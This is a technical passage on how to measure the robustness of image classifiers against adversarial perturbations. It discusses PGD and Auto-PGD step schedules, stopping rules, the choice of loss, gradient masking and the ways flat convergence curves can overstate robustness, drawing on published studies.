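Large steps can instead overshoot the maximum. The one-pixel example in the previous section had a peak at 3, and steps of 2 kept jumping over it from 2 to 4 and back. Doldo and colleagues found that in practice this back-and-forth happens at the edge of the allowed set, often because the loss is still rising towards a maximum outside that set.

Take two pixels, a budget of 8 and the loss $-(\delta_1-12)^2-(\delta_2-3)^2$. From the clean image, steps of 2 lead to (2, 2), (4, 4), (6, 2) and (8, 4). The projection then keeps the first pixel at 8, while the second alternates between 2 and 4 forever. The loss is −17 at both (8, 2) and (8, 4), but −16 at the best allowed point, (8, 3). If the model errs only where the loss is above −16.5, this run will never succeed, but a run with steps of 1 reaches (8, 3) on its eighth step.

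A fixed step confines the run to a grid. With a budget of 8 and steps of 2 from the clean image, each pixel value can change by only nine amounts, from −8 to 8 in steps of 2, if we ignore the limits on brightness. Smaller steps make the grid finer but also shorten the distance the run can cover. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) compared six step sizes, from the whole budget $\epsilon$ down to $\epsilon/75$, over 150 steps on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Even the smallest step size allowed the run to move a total of $2\epsilon$, so distance alone did not decide the result. On average, a step of $\epsilon/10$ worked best under the $L_\infty$ norm and $\epsilon/2$ under the $L_1$ norm.

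### The Auto-PGD schedule

Auto-PGD avoids this choice by starting with large steps and reducing them when progress stalls. The evaluator sets only the loss and the number of steps $N$; Croce and Hein fixed everything else.

The first step size is $2\epsilon$. No pixel value is ever further than that from either edge, so the first step takes every value with a nonzero gradient all the way to an edge. From the second step onwards, Auto-PGD adds momentum, which carries over part of the previous move:

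$$\zeta^{(k+1)} = \Pi_\epsilon\big(\delta^{(k)} + \alpha^{(k)}\,\mathrm{sign}(g^{(k)})\big)$$

$$\delta^{(k+1)} = \Pi_\epsilon\big(\delta^{(k)} + 0.75\,(\zeta^{(k+1)}-\delta^{(k)}) + 0.25\,(\delta^{(k)}-\delta^{(k-1)})\big)$$

The first line is an ordinary PGD step to a provisional point $\zeta$. The second moves three quarters of the way to $\zeta$ and adds a quarter of the previous move. Suppose the first step took a pixel from 0 to 8 and its gradient then turns negative. Ordinary PGD with a step of 16 would move it to −8, while Auto-PGD moves it to 8 − 12 + 2 = −2.

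At each checkpoint, the algorithm checks whether to halve the step size. The first comes after 22% of the steps, and each later interval is 3 percentage points shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of 6%. The schedule below is for a run of 100 steps with a budget of 8 levels.

| Checkpoint (step) | Steps since the last checkpoint | Step size if every checkpoint halves it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 22 | 8 |
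| 41 | 19 | 4 |
| 57 | 16 | 2 |
| 70 | 13 | 1 |
| 80 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 87 | 7 | 0.25 |
| 93 | 6 | 0.125 |

Either of two conditions triggers a halving of the step size. The first is that fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. Between steps 41 and 57, for instance, at least 12 of the 16 steps must raise the loss to avoid triggering this condition. On its own, it would miss some cycles. If the loss keeps repeating the values 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, three in every four steps raise it, but the best loss stays at 1.3. The second condition detects such cycles by checking whether the best loss has failed to improve since the last checkpoint and the step size did not change there.

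After each halving of the step size, the run returns to the best point it has found so far and continues from there. A random restart instead discards the current position. The early steps explore the allowed set, and the later ones refine the best point.

Since the checkpoints are fractions of $N$, a run of 1,000 steps keeps its first step size until step 220. An evaluator who stops that run at step 100 gets only the exploration phase, whereas a run planned for 100 steps would have had seven chances to reduce its step size. In Croce and Hein's loss curves, a larger limit made the loss rise more slowly at first but end higher. An evaluator with less computing time should therefore set a smaller $N$ at the start.

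### Fixed steps against adaptive ones

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six fixed-step versions of PGD on 43 models, using three step sizes, each with and without momentum. Every attack had 100 steps and five restarts. With cross-entropy as the loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. On average, it reduced robust accuracy only slightly more than the most reliable fixed setting did, to 54.00% against 54.84%. The step size could matter far more on individual models, as these four CIFAR-10 defences show. The figures are robust accuracies, and the PGD columns are without momentum.

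| Defence | PGD, step $\epsilon/10$ | PGD, step $\epsilon/4$ | PGD, step $2\epsilon$ | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 44.93% | 44.83% | 46.46% | 44.56% |
| Ensemble trained for diversity | 7.27% | 5.96% | 17.23% | 3.53% |
| Restricted hidden space | 17.04% | 13.79% | 4.39% | 4.48% |
| Feature scattering | 67.38% | 66.79% | 57.31% | 62.03% |

For the adversarially trained model, any reasonable step size gives nearly the same robustness estimate. The ensemble looks almost three times as robust with steps of $2\epsilon$ as with steps of $\epsilon/4$, while the model with a restricted hidden space looks less robust with the larger steps. Croce and Hein think that defences for which the largest step works best have probably made the loss unsuitable for gradient ascent, so that PGD with huge steps acts like an informed random search. On the feature-scattering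 model, Auto-PGD was a weaker attack than PGD with huge steps, but both greatly overstated the model's robustness, since AutoAttack, which adds other losses and methods, reduced its accuracy to 36.64%.

Doldo and colleagues dispute that adaptive steps are stronger. On seven CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 models, they compared Auto-PGD with PGD at a fixed step of $\epsilon/4$, using cross-entropy for both. The fixed step gave lower accuracy on five models, by between 7 and 12 points on four of them. One of those four, with a clean accuracy of 89.69%, seems to be a network that Croce and Hein also tested. With the same loss and budget, Auto-PGD reduced its accuracy to 61.47% in Croce and Hein's tests, but only to 69.35% in theirs. This gap of almost eight points suggests a problem with Doldo and colleagues' set-up. It also suggests that evaluators should run fixed-step PGD, which takes little compute,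 as a check on the adaptive attack.

### Stopping when a point repeats

An evaluator can also use the circling that makes fixed steps inefficient to decide when to stop an attack. Doldo and colleagues' version of PGD records every perturbation it visits. After each step, it stops attacking the image if the model misclassifies it, which means the attack has succeeded, or if the perturbation is one it has already visited.

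Giving up is safe because each step of ordinary PGD depends only on the current perturbation. Write the update as $\delta^{(k+1)} = F(\delta^{(k)})$, and suppose the perturbation at step $t$ equals the one at an earlier step $s$. Then

$$\delta^{(t+1)} = F(\delta^{(t)}) = F(\delta^{(s)}) = \delta^{(s+1)}$$

and the same holds for every later step. From then on the run can only revisit the points between steps $s$ and $t$. The attack has already checked all of them, and the model classified each one correctly, so no number of further steps will produce a success.

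The argument requires the model to return the same gradient whenever it is given the same input, so it does not apply to defences with random components. It also requires a fixed step size and no momentum. In Auto-PGD, the next move also depends on the previous point and the current step size, so returning to an earlier point does not guarantee that the attack will repeat the same path. To save memory, the implementation stores a hash, a short code computed from the whole perturbation. Two different perturbations could in principle share a hash and wrongly end a run, though the measured accuracies gave no sign of this.

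Doldo and colleagues tested 12 models from RobustBench with a limit of 1,000 steps per image. Cycle detection left every robust accuracy unchanged to two decimal places. It saved 42% to 92% of the steps on the five ImageNet models and 46% to 96% on the three CIFAR-10 models. On CIFAR-100, it saved about 96% for two models and under 2% for the other two, where the extra bookkeeping made the attack slightly slower.

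On a finite grid, every run must eventually repeat a point, but this may take far longer than any evaluator can wait. The grid for a CIFAR image has more than $10^{2900}$ points, because each of the 3,072 pixel values can take nine values. On one CIFAR-100 model, half of the failed runs had cycled by step 34. On the two models with almost no savings, the median failed run used all 1,000 steps without repeating a point. One CIFAR-10 run entered a cycle of two points only after 845 steps, and another entered a cycle of four after 934. A run that reaches the limit without cycling was therefore not necessarily about to succeed.

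A cycle also doesn't show that the attack would fail from other starting points or with other step sizes or losses. In the two-pixel example, the attack cycles forever next to an adversarial example with steps of 2, but reaches it with steps of 1. Doldo and colleagues tried a variant that jumps to a new random start whenever it detects a cycle, within a total of 500 steps. On the five CIFAR models where cycles were common enough to save many steps, this lowered robust accuracy by a further 0.10 to 0.34 points. The larger ensemble of attacks behind the RobustBench figures made more difference. Fixed-step PGD came within 1 point of those figures on all but one of the ImageNet models, but the gap reached 7 points on CIFAR-100. All of that gap comes from adversarial examples that a single PGD run missed, including some on images where the run had provably finished.

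### Harmless and risky stopping rules

An evaluator can stop attacking an image at the first success without affecting robust accuracy, since one adversarial example is enough to count the image as broken. Doldo and colleagues found that the median successful attack took only two or three steps on all 12 models. The PGD code they examined in three popular libraries did not check for success during the attack, so it ran the full number of steps on every image. This wastes computation, and the attack can also move past an adversarial example and return a later point that is not adversarial.

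Stopping at the first success matters if the evaluator wants to measure something other than robust accuracy on a deterministic model. The loss at that point may be far below its maximum, so it can't be used to measure the worst-case loss. If a model's outputs are random, the first error may also be due to chance. Croce and Hein note that continuing to raise the cross-entropy after the first error helps against such models, because it lowers their confidence in the true class.

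Stopping a run once it enters an exact cycle does not harm its result, and the saved steps can be used for new starting points. Doldo and colleagues observed that the similarity between successive gradient signs settles at a constant value once a run is cycling, and they suggest that this could be used to stop earlier. In their own tests, they stopped only on exact repeats, because a run that has merely come close to an earlier point may still move away from it.

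A small fixed limit is riskier because it stops the attack on easy and hard images at the same step. Stopping when the loss has nearly levelled off is riskier too. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, judged 20 steps sufficient for small networks trained on pictures of clothing because the loss had levelled off before the limit. Each step was a quarter of the budget, so the run could travel $5\epsilon$, which was far enough. But the loss also levels off when a run circles a maximum without reaching it. Auto-PGD halves the step size when the loss stalls, which is a better response than stopping.

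By default, each Auto-PGD run in AutoAttack gets 100 steps, whether or not the loss is still rising at the end. Auto-PGD's checkpoints monitor progress, but they only adjust the step size. The fixed limit is easy to mistake for a convergence test, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists "automatic convergence checks" among the reasons for AutoAttack's popularity.

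### What the default limit costs

Liang and colleagues examined how often the default limit of 100 steps is too low. They ran Auto-PGD and FAB, the part of AutoAttack that looks for the smallest successful change, on 88 images from CIFAR-10 and 85 from ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They raised the limit to 500 steps for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for ImageNet-100, and recorded the step at which each attack found its best value. For many images this came after the default limit, and the step varied widely from image to image. They concluded that the default mostly stops attacks too early, and that even their higher limits might not be enough.

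For Auto-PGD, this overstates the problem. If Liang and colleagues used the standard schedule, a 500-step run does not reduce its step size until step 110, and a 1,000-step run does not until step 220. Either run's best value will usually come after step 100, even if a run planned for 100 steps would have done just as well. A late best value also does not necessarily change the robust accuracy, since the attack may have caused a misclassification much earlier.

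Their accuracy figures suggest a smaller effect. On the CIFAR-10 model with an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.03, Auto-PGD reduced accuracy to 67.33% when they combined its results for the cross-entropy and margin losses. Adding the adversarial examples found by PWCF, their solver with a stationarity test, lowered this only to 67.26%. On ImageNet-100, it lowered accuracy from 45.20% to 45.12%. The largest drop in their $L_2$ tests was 0.40 percentage points. PWCF might have missed some of the same adversarial examples as Auto-PGD, so these differences are a lower limit on how much Auto-PGD overstated robust accuracy.

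Some evaluators now deliberately use fewer steps than the default. In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, Wang (2026) cut the number of steps from 100 to 40, left out FAB and used only a quarter of the CIFAR test images. Wang reasoned that an attack usually breaks vulnerable images within a few steps and that extra steps rarely break the robust ones. The resulting accuracies were about 0.5% higher than those on the RobustBench leaderboard, and Wang acknowledges that the shorter attack misses some borderline images.

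That difference is small, but we can't determine from the comparison how much of it is due to the missing steps. Testing 2,500 of the 10,000 CIFAR images gives a standard error of about 0.8 points for a model with 70% robust accuracy, which is larger than the reported difference. Most models on the leaderboard are also adversarially trained, and the results above suggest that attacks on such models tend to succeed quickly or not at all. But on Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network, going from 40 to 100 steps in a single PGD run lowered accuracy by 1.4 points.

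Wang argues that the shortened attack still allows a fair comparison between models because all of them face the same settings. This holds only if the attack misses about as many adversarial examples on each model. As Wang acknowledges, the paper's new classifier makes gradients less useful to an attacker, so a 40-step attack may miss more examples on it than on the original models. The new classifier's reported gains on CIFAR range from 0.4 to 5.6 points, and an extra half-point of missed examples would cancel the smallest of them.

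## Why a flat loss curve can mislead

Evaluators often judge whether an attack has finished by plotting its loss against the step number. If the curve levels off, they conclude that the attack has found the worst case. This conclusion depends on three assumptions:

1. If any allowed perturbation causes an error, the one with the highest loss does.
2. The loss stopped rising because there was nothing higher to find, and not because the gradient stopped being useful.
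3. The plotted curve, usually an average over many inputs, describes every input in it.

Each of these can be false while the curve looks perfectly healthy.

### The highest loss need not be an error

Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the true class, but whether the model errs also depends on how the other classes share the rest. In the earlier three-class example, a perturbation that left the true class at 0.40 and both rivals at 0.30 was harmless, yet its loss (0.92) was higher than that of a successful one (0.80). The gradient of cross-entropy helps to explain how an attack ends up at the harmless one:

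$$\nabla \mathrm{CE} = -(1-p_y)\,\nabla z_y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla z_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of class $i$. The formula weights each rival by its probability, so when the true class is at 0.40 and two rivals are at 0.30 each, the attack puts equal weight on raising both rivals, although only one of them has to overtake the true class.

Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, make this a general objection to attacks on cross-entropy. Since a model errs only when the loss is at least $\log 2$, cross-entropy gives an upper bound on the error:

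$$\mathbf{1}[\text{error}] \le \mathrm{CE}/\log 2$$

A developer who lowers the cross-entropy loss also limits the classification error, which is why cross-entropy works well for training. An attacker who raises the loss has no guarantee of raising the error, which can stay at zero.

Their example has $K$ classes. Suppose $K = 10$ and one perturbation gives the true class a probability of 0.11, one rival 0.09 and the other eight 0.10 each. The prediction is right and the loss is 2.21. Another perturbation gives the true class 0.49 and a single rival 0.51, so the prediction is wrong, but the loss is only 0.71. As $K$ grows, the loss for the harmless perturbation can grow without limit, while the loss for the adversarial one stays near 0.69.

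Robey and colleagues propose maximising the margin instead, with a separate search for each wrong class. This method is guaranteed to find an existing adversarial example only if the searches reach the global maximum, which a gradient attack may not do.

They tested the idea on nine of the most robust CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench, using 30 steps per wrong class and a single start. The resulting accuracies were only 0.03 to 0.17 points above those from AutoAttack. Auto-PGD with 30 steps and a targeted loss matched or slightly beat their attack on all nine models, so the result is stronger evidence for aiming at each wrong class in turn than for their optimiser.

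### Margin and logit-ratio losses

Attacks used the margin as a loss well before this argument. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) compared seven losses on 1,000 MNIST attacks, each seeking the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong class. In the average-case test, attacks using cross-entropy always succeeded but needed a mean $L_2$ distance of 4.35, compared with 3.47 for the margin between scores. Attacks using a margin between probabilities succeeded only 44% of the time. Probabilities hardly change around a confidently classified image, so a loss built from them starts out almost flat.

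The scores, also known as logits, have no fixed scale. Multiplying all of them by 100 leaves every prediction the same but multiplies the margin by 100. Croce and Hein therefore divide the margin by another difference between scores, which gives the difference of logits ratio, or DLR:

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x) = \frac{\max_{j\neq y} z_j - z_y}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}}$$

The denominator is the highest score minus the third highest. For the cat picture with scores of 4.0, 2.5 and 1.0, the DLR is −1.5/3.0 = −0.5, and it is still −0.5 if the scores are 400, 250 and 100. The DLR always has the same sign as the margin. The denominator also steers the attack towards points where one rival class scores close to the true class and well above the third class.

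Across 43 models, Auto-PGD reduced average robust accuracy to 54.00% with the cross-entropy loss, 49.46% with the margin loss and 48.53% with the DLR loss. On individual models, the margin loss left robust accuracy up to 21 points higher than DLR did, and never more than 5 points lower.

The results are more mixed in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025), where Yu, Xu and colleagues ran the same 100-step PGD attack with each loss. All figures in the table below are robust accuracies, and the last column gives the AutoAttack result from RobustBench.

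| Defence | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural level sets, CIFAR-10 | 79.12% | 40.07% | 45.10% | 39.77% |
| Adversarial weight perturbation, CIFAR-10 | 63.18% | 60.51% | 60.60% | 60.04% |
| MMA training, CIFAR-10 | 47.69% | 48.66% | 48.69% | 39.76% |
| YOPO, CIFAR-10 | 46.05% | 47.02% | 47.55% | 44.83% |
| TRADES, MNIST | 93.69% | 93.88% | 94.49% | 92.71% |

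The margin loss beat cross-entropy on 12 of the 15 CIFAR-10 models under an $L_\infty$ budget, usually by 1 to 3 points. It was slightly weaker on all five MNIST models. On the MMA model, the three losses gave robustness estimates within a point of each other, but all three estimates were too high by about 8 points or more. Agreement between losses is therefore poor evidence that an attack has found the worst case.

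*Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes one way the margin misleads an attack. The margin is the sum of two terms, the best rival's score and the negative of the true-class score, and their gradients may point in opposite directions. Suppose the input is a single number. Moving it right lowers the true-class score by 3 per unit, and moving it left raises the rival's score by 1 per unit. Moving right therefore raises the margin by 2 per unit at first, so the attack goes right. If the true-class score soon stops falling there, while the rival's score keeps rising on the left, the only adversarial examples may be on the left. The attack's margin then levels off on the right, and the prediction stays correct.

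Their attack optimises one part of the margin for its first 20 steps and the whole margin for the remaining 80. It alternates which part it starts with from one restart to the next. They used it to study label smoothing, which trains a model to spread some probability evenly over the wrong classes. An otherwise ordinary CIFAR-10 network with label smoothing kept 10.86% accuracy under PGD and 0% under the two-stage attack. For an adversarially trained network, label smoothing appeared to raise robust accuracy from 45.32% to 51.15% under PGD. Under the two-stage attack, accuracy was 44.70% without label smoothing and 44.54% with it, so the apparent gain came entirely from using the weaker attack.

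DLR's denominator can also make an attack fail. Pintor and colleagues attacked a defence that adds a "reject" class for suspicious inputs. Auto-PGD reduced accuracy to 2% with cross-entropy, but only to 20% with DLR. The model gave nearly equal scores to all classes for inputs unlike its training data, so the denominator became tiny and the loss saturated. On another defence, which uses a detector to reject attacked inputs, accuracy was 3% with cross-entropy and 68% with DLR, because the DLR attack did not avoid rejection. They tested each model on 100 images, but gaps this large are far beyond sampling error.

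### Flat because the gradient has vanished

An attack that maximises cross-entropy can also fail to move at all. Suppose a two-class model gives the true class a score 120 higher than its rival. The rival's probability is about $e^{-120}$, or $8\times10^{-53}$. The smallest positive number in the usual 32-bit format is about $1.4\times10^{-45}$, so the computer stores the probability as zero. The true class then gets a probability of exactly 1, and the loss and both terms of its gradient are zero. PGD uses the sign of the gradient to choose its step, and the sign of zero is zero, so it stays where it is and its loss curve is flat at zero.

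Part of the gradient disappears at much smaller gaps:

| Score gap | Rival's probability | Stored true-class probability | What is left of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.9933 | both terms |
| 20 | $2\times10^{-9}$ | 1 | the rival's term |
| 120 | $8\times10^{-53}$, stored as 0 | 1 | nothing |

At a gap of 20 between the true-class score and the rival's, the software can still store the rival's probability, but adding it to 1 gives exactly 1 after rounding. The attack's gradient then has a term for raising the rival's score but none for lowering the true-class score.

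The vanished gradient does not make the model robust. Dividing both scores by 100 restores the gradient without changing any prediction, because dividing by a positive number preserves the order of the scores. The gap falls from 120 to 1.2, and the true-class probability falls to 0.77. Running the attack in 64-bit arithmetic would also help here, because that format can store $e^{-120}$ and PGD takes full-sized steps however small the gradient is. Using the margin as the loss avoids the problem because its gradient contains no probabilities.

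Defensive distillation, an early defence, could flatten an attack's loss curve by accident. It divides a network's scores by a "temperature", such as 100, during training but not in use. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* found that the scores of a distilled network had a mean $L_1$ norm of 482, against 5.8 for an ordinary one. These large scores made most of the wrong-class probabilities, and the gradients with them, round to zero. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) shrank the scores before computing probabilities and made two other minor changes to a standard attack. The modified attack produced the chosen wrong class for 96.4% of images.

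*Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"* (2017) found the same kind of failure in networks trained to keep their units saturated, so that a change in a unit's input barely affects its output. The nonzero gradient entries were sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than in an ordinary network. Attacks succeeded once the gradient estimates were numerically stable.

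The 79.12% in the first row of the loss comparison has the same cause. Croce and Hein had already attacked the level-set defence and found that almost every gradient entry was zero. They got a much more accurate estimate of its robustness just by dividing the scores by a constant. Yu and colleagues instead divide the scores by the current gap between the top two, so a gap of 120 becomes 1. They treat this divisor as a constant when computing the gradient. This change alone lowered the model's accuracy under the cross-entropy attack from 79.12% to 40.15%.

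They also blame rounding for cross-entropy's weaker results on other models, but the evidence is less direct. As a run approaches the decision boundary, the gap shrinks and the scaling grows, so nearly all the weight among the rivals moves to the strongest one and the loss behaves like the margin. This could explain the gains of 2 or 3 points on ordinary adversarially trained models. On the MMA model, rescaling left accuracy at 47.05% to 47.24%, still more than 7 points above the AutoAttack figure, so something other than rounding must have limited the attack.

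*Generating Adversarial Samples in Mini-Batches May Be Detrimental To Adversarial Robustness* (2023) traces some weak attacks to evaluation code that averages the loss over a batch of images, a common practice. Averaging over $N$ images divides each image's gradient by $N$. In exact arithmetic this would not change the signs of the gradient's entries, but on a computer it can turn small entries into zeros, especially in 16-bit formats. Summing the losses instead avoids the division.

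### Rounded inputs, random outputs and rugged surfaces

Saturation is one form of gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) studies defences whose design makes masking unavoidable. The paper calls gradients "shattered" when they are missing or wrong, which can result from numerical instability or a component with no useful derivative.

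Suppose a defence rounds each brightness value to the nearest multiple of 16 before classifying the image. Values of 100, 101 and 102 all become 96. The derivative of the rounding step is zero almost everywhere, so the loss stays flat during PGD. But 105 rounds to 112, so an attacker with a budget of 8 can raise a value from 100 to 105 and change what the classifier receives by 16 levels.

Athalye and colleagues get round this with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. The attack runs the real defence on the forward pass and replaces the component that has no useful gradient with a smooth approximation only when computing the gradient. For example, rounding returns roughly what it was given, so the attack can treat its derivative as 1. Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps. Using the approximation on the forward pass as well makes the attack much weaker or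 useless, because it then targets a different model.

Pintor and colleagues applied this to a defence that compresses images with JPEG and also distorts the model's output scores. Adversarial examples made on the undefended model had left the defended model's accuracy at 74%. An attack that used approximate derivatives and a loss that favoured confident errors reduced it to 1%.

Random defences cause a different problem. If the model crops or rescales each input at random, every gradient describes one random version of the model, and steps computed from different versions partly cancel. The loss may jump up and down around a level average even though a better direction exists. The remedy is to average the gradient over many random draws $t$:

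$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}_t\big[L(f(t(x)),y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla L(f(t(x)),y)\big]$$

This averaging is called Expectation over Transformation. Pintor and colleagues used the same kind of averaging on a model that isn't random but has an extremely jagged loss, sampling 2,000 points around each input. Accuracy fell from 67% to 9%, but they also ran more steps and kept the best point on each path, so averaging may not account for all of the drop.

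Gradients can also shrink or explode when a defence processes the input through a long loop, which acts like a very deep network. Athalye and colleagues handle this by writing the input as $x = h(z)$ and searching over $z$. They choose a differentiable $h$ whose outputs the loop leaves unchanged, so the attack doesn't have to differentiate through the loop.

An accurate gradient may still lead an attack to a poor local maximum. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, plotted the loss around images for models trained to keep their scores small or similar across inputs, and found that the surfaces could contain many local maxima. On MNIST, a model trained with logit squeezing, one of these methods, had 70.6% accuracy after one run of 40 small PGD steps and 39.0% after one run of 200 larger ones. With 10,000 random starts, accuracy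 fell to 5.0%. Many of those runs could have ended with a flat loss and passed a stationarity test such as FOSC, because they had reached real but low local maxima.

### What an average curve hides

Suppose an evaluator attacks three inputs of a two-class model. With two classes, a loss above 0.69 always means the model has misclassified the input. The attack broke input A early, input B is robust, and the attack on input C is still improving.

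| Step | Loss on A | Loss on B | Loss on C | Mean loss | Mean of running best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| 20 | 3.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.60 | 1.63 |
| 30 | 3.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.60 | 1.67 |
| 40 | 3.7 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.60 | 1.70 |

The mean loss stays flat because the loss on input A falls by as much as it rises on input C. An evaluator who stops at step 20 counts the model as robust on C, although the attack succeeds there by step 30. The running best is the highest loss reached so far on each input. It can't fall, so a drop in loss on one input no longer cancels a rise on another.

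In a larger test set, even the mean of the running best is hard to interpret. If the loss is still rising by 0.05 per step on ten of 1,000 inputs and has stopped rising on the rest, the mean rises by only 0.0005 per step, which would be invisible on most plots. After ten more steps, the loss on each of those ten inputs has risen by 0.5, and if that is enough to break them, robust accuracy drops by one percentage point. The mean can also keep rising long after every surviving input has stalled, because cross-entropy has no upper limit and the loss can keep growing on inputs that are already broken.

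Plotting a separate curve for each surviving input avoids both problems. Pintor and colleagues build a running-best curve for every input and use it to check automatically for unfinished runs. An evaluator measuring robust accuracy should track the best margin as well as the best loss, because the point with the highest cross-entropy may be classified correctly even when the attack found another point that was misclassified. If the model is randomised, the running best needs repeated evaluations, because lucky draws can raise it without any improvement in the perturbation.

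The best loss found so far may stop rising while it is still far from the maximum. Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 steps on four robust models, using seven step sizes, and plotted the best loss so far averaged over 1,000 test images. The curves tended to level off below the values that Auto-PGD reached. Restarts can produce the same effect on a single image. Mosbach and colleagues plotted the final losses of 10,000 runs per image and found cases where only a good starting point took the loss above $\log 10$, the level that guarantees an error with ten classes. Averaging over those runs would hide the rare ones that succeeded.

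### The Fashion-MNIST trajectory study

Durgule tested directly whether the path of an attack reveals how robust a model is. The study used Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing, and three copies of a small network. One had ordinary training, and the other two had adversarial training with budgets of 0.1 and 0.2 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. For each model, Durgule recorded a single 20-step PGD run on 3,000 images that the model classified correctly before the attack. A separate test with three restarts measured robust accuracy:

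| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 0.1 | Robust accuracy at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.61% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, budget 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| Adversarial, budget 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

The mean loss curves of the two adversarially trained models looked much alike and ended close together, at 0.388 and 0.440, although the models' robust accuracy differed by 60 points. Durgule concludes that mean loss does not reliably distinguish levels of robustness. The step at which each image first failed separated the models more clearly. Most images failed after one step on the ordinary model, failures were scattered over the run on the model trained at 0.1, and many images survived the whole attack on the model trained at 0.2.

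The comparison is weaker than it appears, because the published curves come from attacks with a budget of 0.1, while the 60-point difference is at 0.2. At 0.1 the two models differ by only 2.3 points, so one would expect similar loss curves. A fair test would compare the loss curves at 0.2. Durgule recorded those runs but did not present them.

The abstract also describes gradient alignment, the cosine similarity between the gradients at successive steps, as similar for the two models. This value is 1 when the gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. At the first step, however, it differed greatly, averaging 0.758 for the model trained at 0.1 and 0.198 for the one trained at 0.2. The model trained at 0.2 had less stable gradients but was more robust at both budgets, so stable gradients are not a sign of robustness.

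Recording errors gives the failure steps an advantage that has little to do with the shape of the path. The share of images that never fail is the accuracy under that one run. The study covers one dataset, one attack and one network with two convolutional layers, and Durgule cautions against treating the results as universal. The failure steps are still worth plotting next to the loss when evaluating a model, because they show whether the attack was still breaking new images when it reached its limit.

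## Why a flat robust-accuracy curve can mislead

A second curve plots robust accuracy after each step, calculated by counting the images the model has misclassified by then. It is based directly on errors, so a high loss on a harmless perturbation can't distort it. Many evaluators judge convergence by this curve, as Carlini and colleagues recommend in their 2019 guidelines.

### The plateau and doubling tests

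The guidelines describe two tests. The evaluator plots attack success against the number of iterations, on at least a few inputs, and checks that the curve levels off. The evaluator also doubles the iterations and checks that the success rate does not rise. If either test fails, the attack needs more steps. For a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues expect gradient attacks to converge within 100 or 1,000 steps. They see little reason to stop at 100, since few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000.

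A pass means that this attack, with this loss, step size and set of starting points, gains little from running twice as long. It is no evidence about other losses or methods, and only weak evidence about far longer runs. One case in the guidelines needed a million iterations of gradient descent. An evaluator who began with 100 steps would have had to double the step count 14 times to reach a million.

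Accuracy changes only when an image's margin crosses zero, so the curve can be flat while the attack is still making progress. Suppose a group of images has a margin of −3 after 100 steps, and the attack raises it by 0.01 per step. After 200 steps the margin is −2, no image has failed, and the doubling test passes. The images fail just after step 400. Plotting the margins of the surviving images would show that they were still rising.

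The curve can also level off well above the accuracy that a different attack would give. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026), four CIFAR-10 networks trained with a new method had a mean accuracy of 55.37% under 10 steps of PGD, 54.76% under 20 and 54.63% under 50. The drop from 20 steps to 50 was only 0.13 points, which most evaluators would accept as a plateau. AutoAttack reduced the mean accuracy to 50.45%.

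The doubling test is bound to pass when the failed PGD runs are cycling, because extra steps then change nothing. On four of the seven CIFAR models that Doldo and colleagues tested, PGD gave the same accuracy to two decimal places at 500 and 1,000 steps. Failed runs on these models had typically begun to cycle within about 40 steps. On one of the four, accuracy was 59.61% at both limits under PGD but 58.38% under Auto-PGD. Doubling the steps also lowered accuracy by less than 0.1 points on every CIFAR-100 model, even though the gap between PGD's accuracy and the RobustBench figures was much larger.

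Auto-PGD's schedule depends on the planned number of steps, so a 200-step run may fail on some images where a 100-step run succeeded. The evaluator should therefore keep the adversarial examples from both runs.

### When each restart rarely succeeds

Evaluators can apply the same test to restarts by doubling their number. This works poorly when each restart has only a small chance of success. Suppose a model classifies 1,000 images correctly, 200 of them have an adversarial example within the budget, and each restart finds it with probability 0.001. The true robust accuracy is 80%. After $R$ independent restarts, the expected share of images that the attack has broken is

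$$0.2\,\big(1-0.999^{R}\big)$$

| Restarts | Expected images broken | Measured robust accuracy | Overstatement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.8% | 19.8 |
| 20 | 4 | 99.6% | 19.6 |
| 100 | 19 | 98.1% | 18.1 |
| 1,000 | 126 | 87.4% | 7.4 |
| 3,000 | 190 | 81.0% | 1.0 |

Going from ten restarts to twenty lowers measured accuracy by 0.2 points. The curve looks flat, but measured accuracy is still more than 19 points too high. The evaluator would need about 3,000 restarts to find 95% of the breakable images.

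Doubling the number of restarts several times is more informative than doubling it once. While successes are rare, each doubling breaks about twice as many new images as the one before, such as 2 between 10 and 20 restarts and then 4 between 20 and 40. When the search is close to finished, each doubling breaks fewer new images than the last. With only 1,000 images, though, the difference between 2 and 4 could easily be chance.

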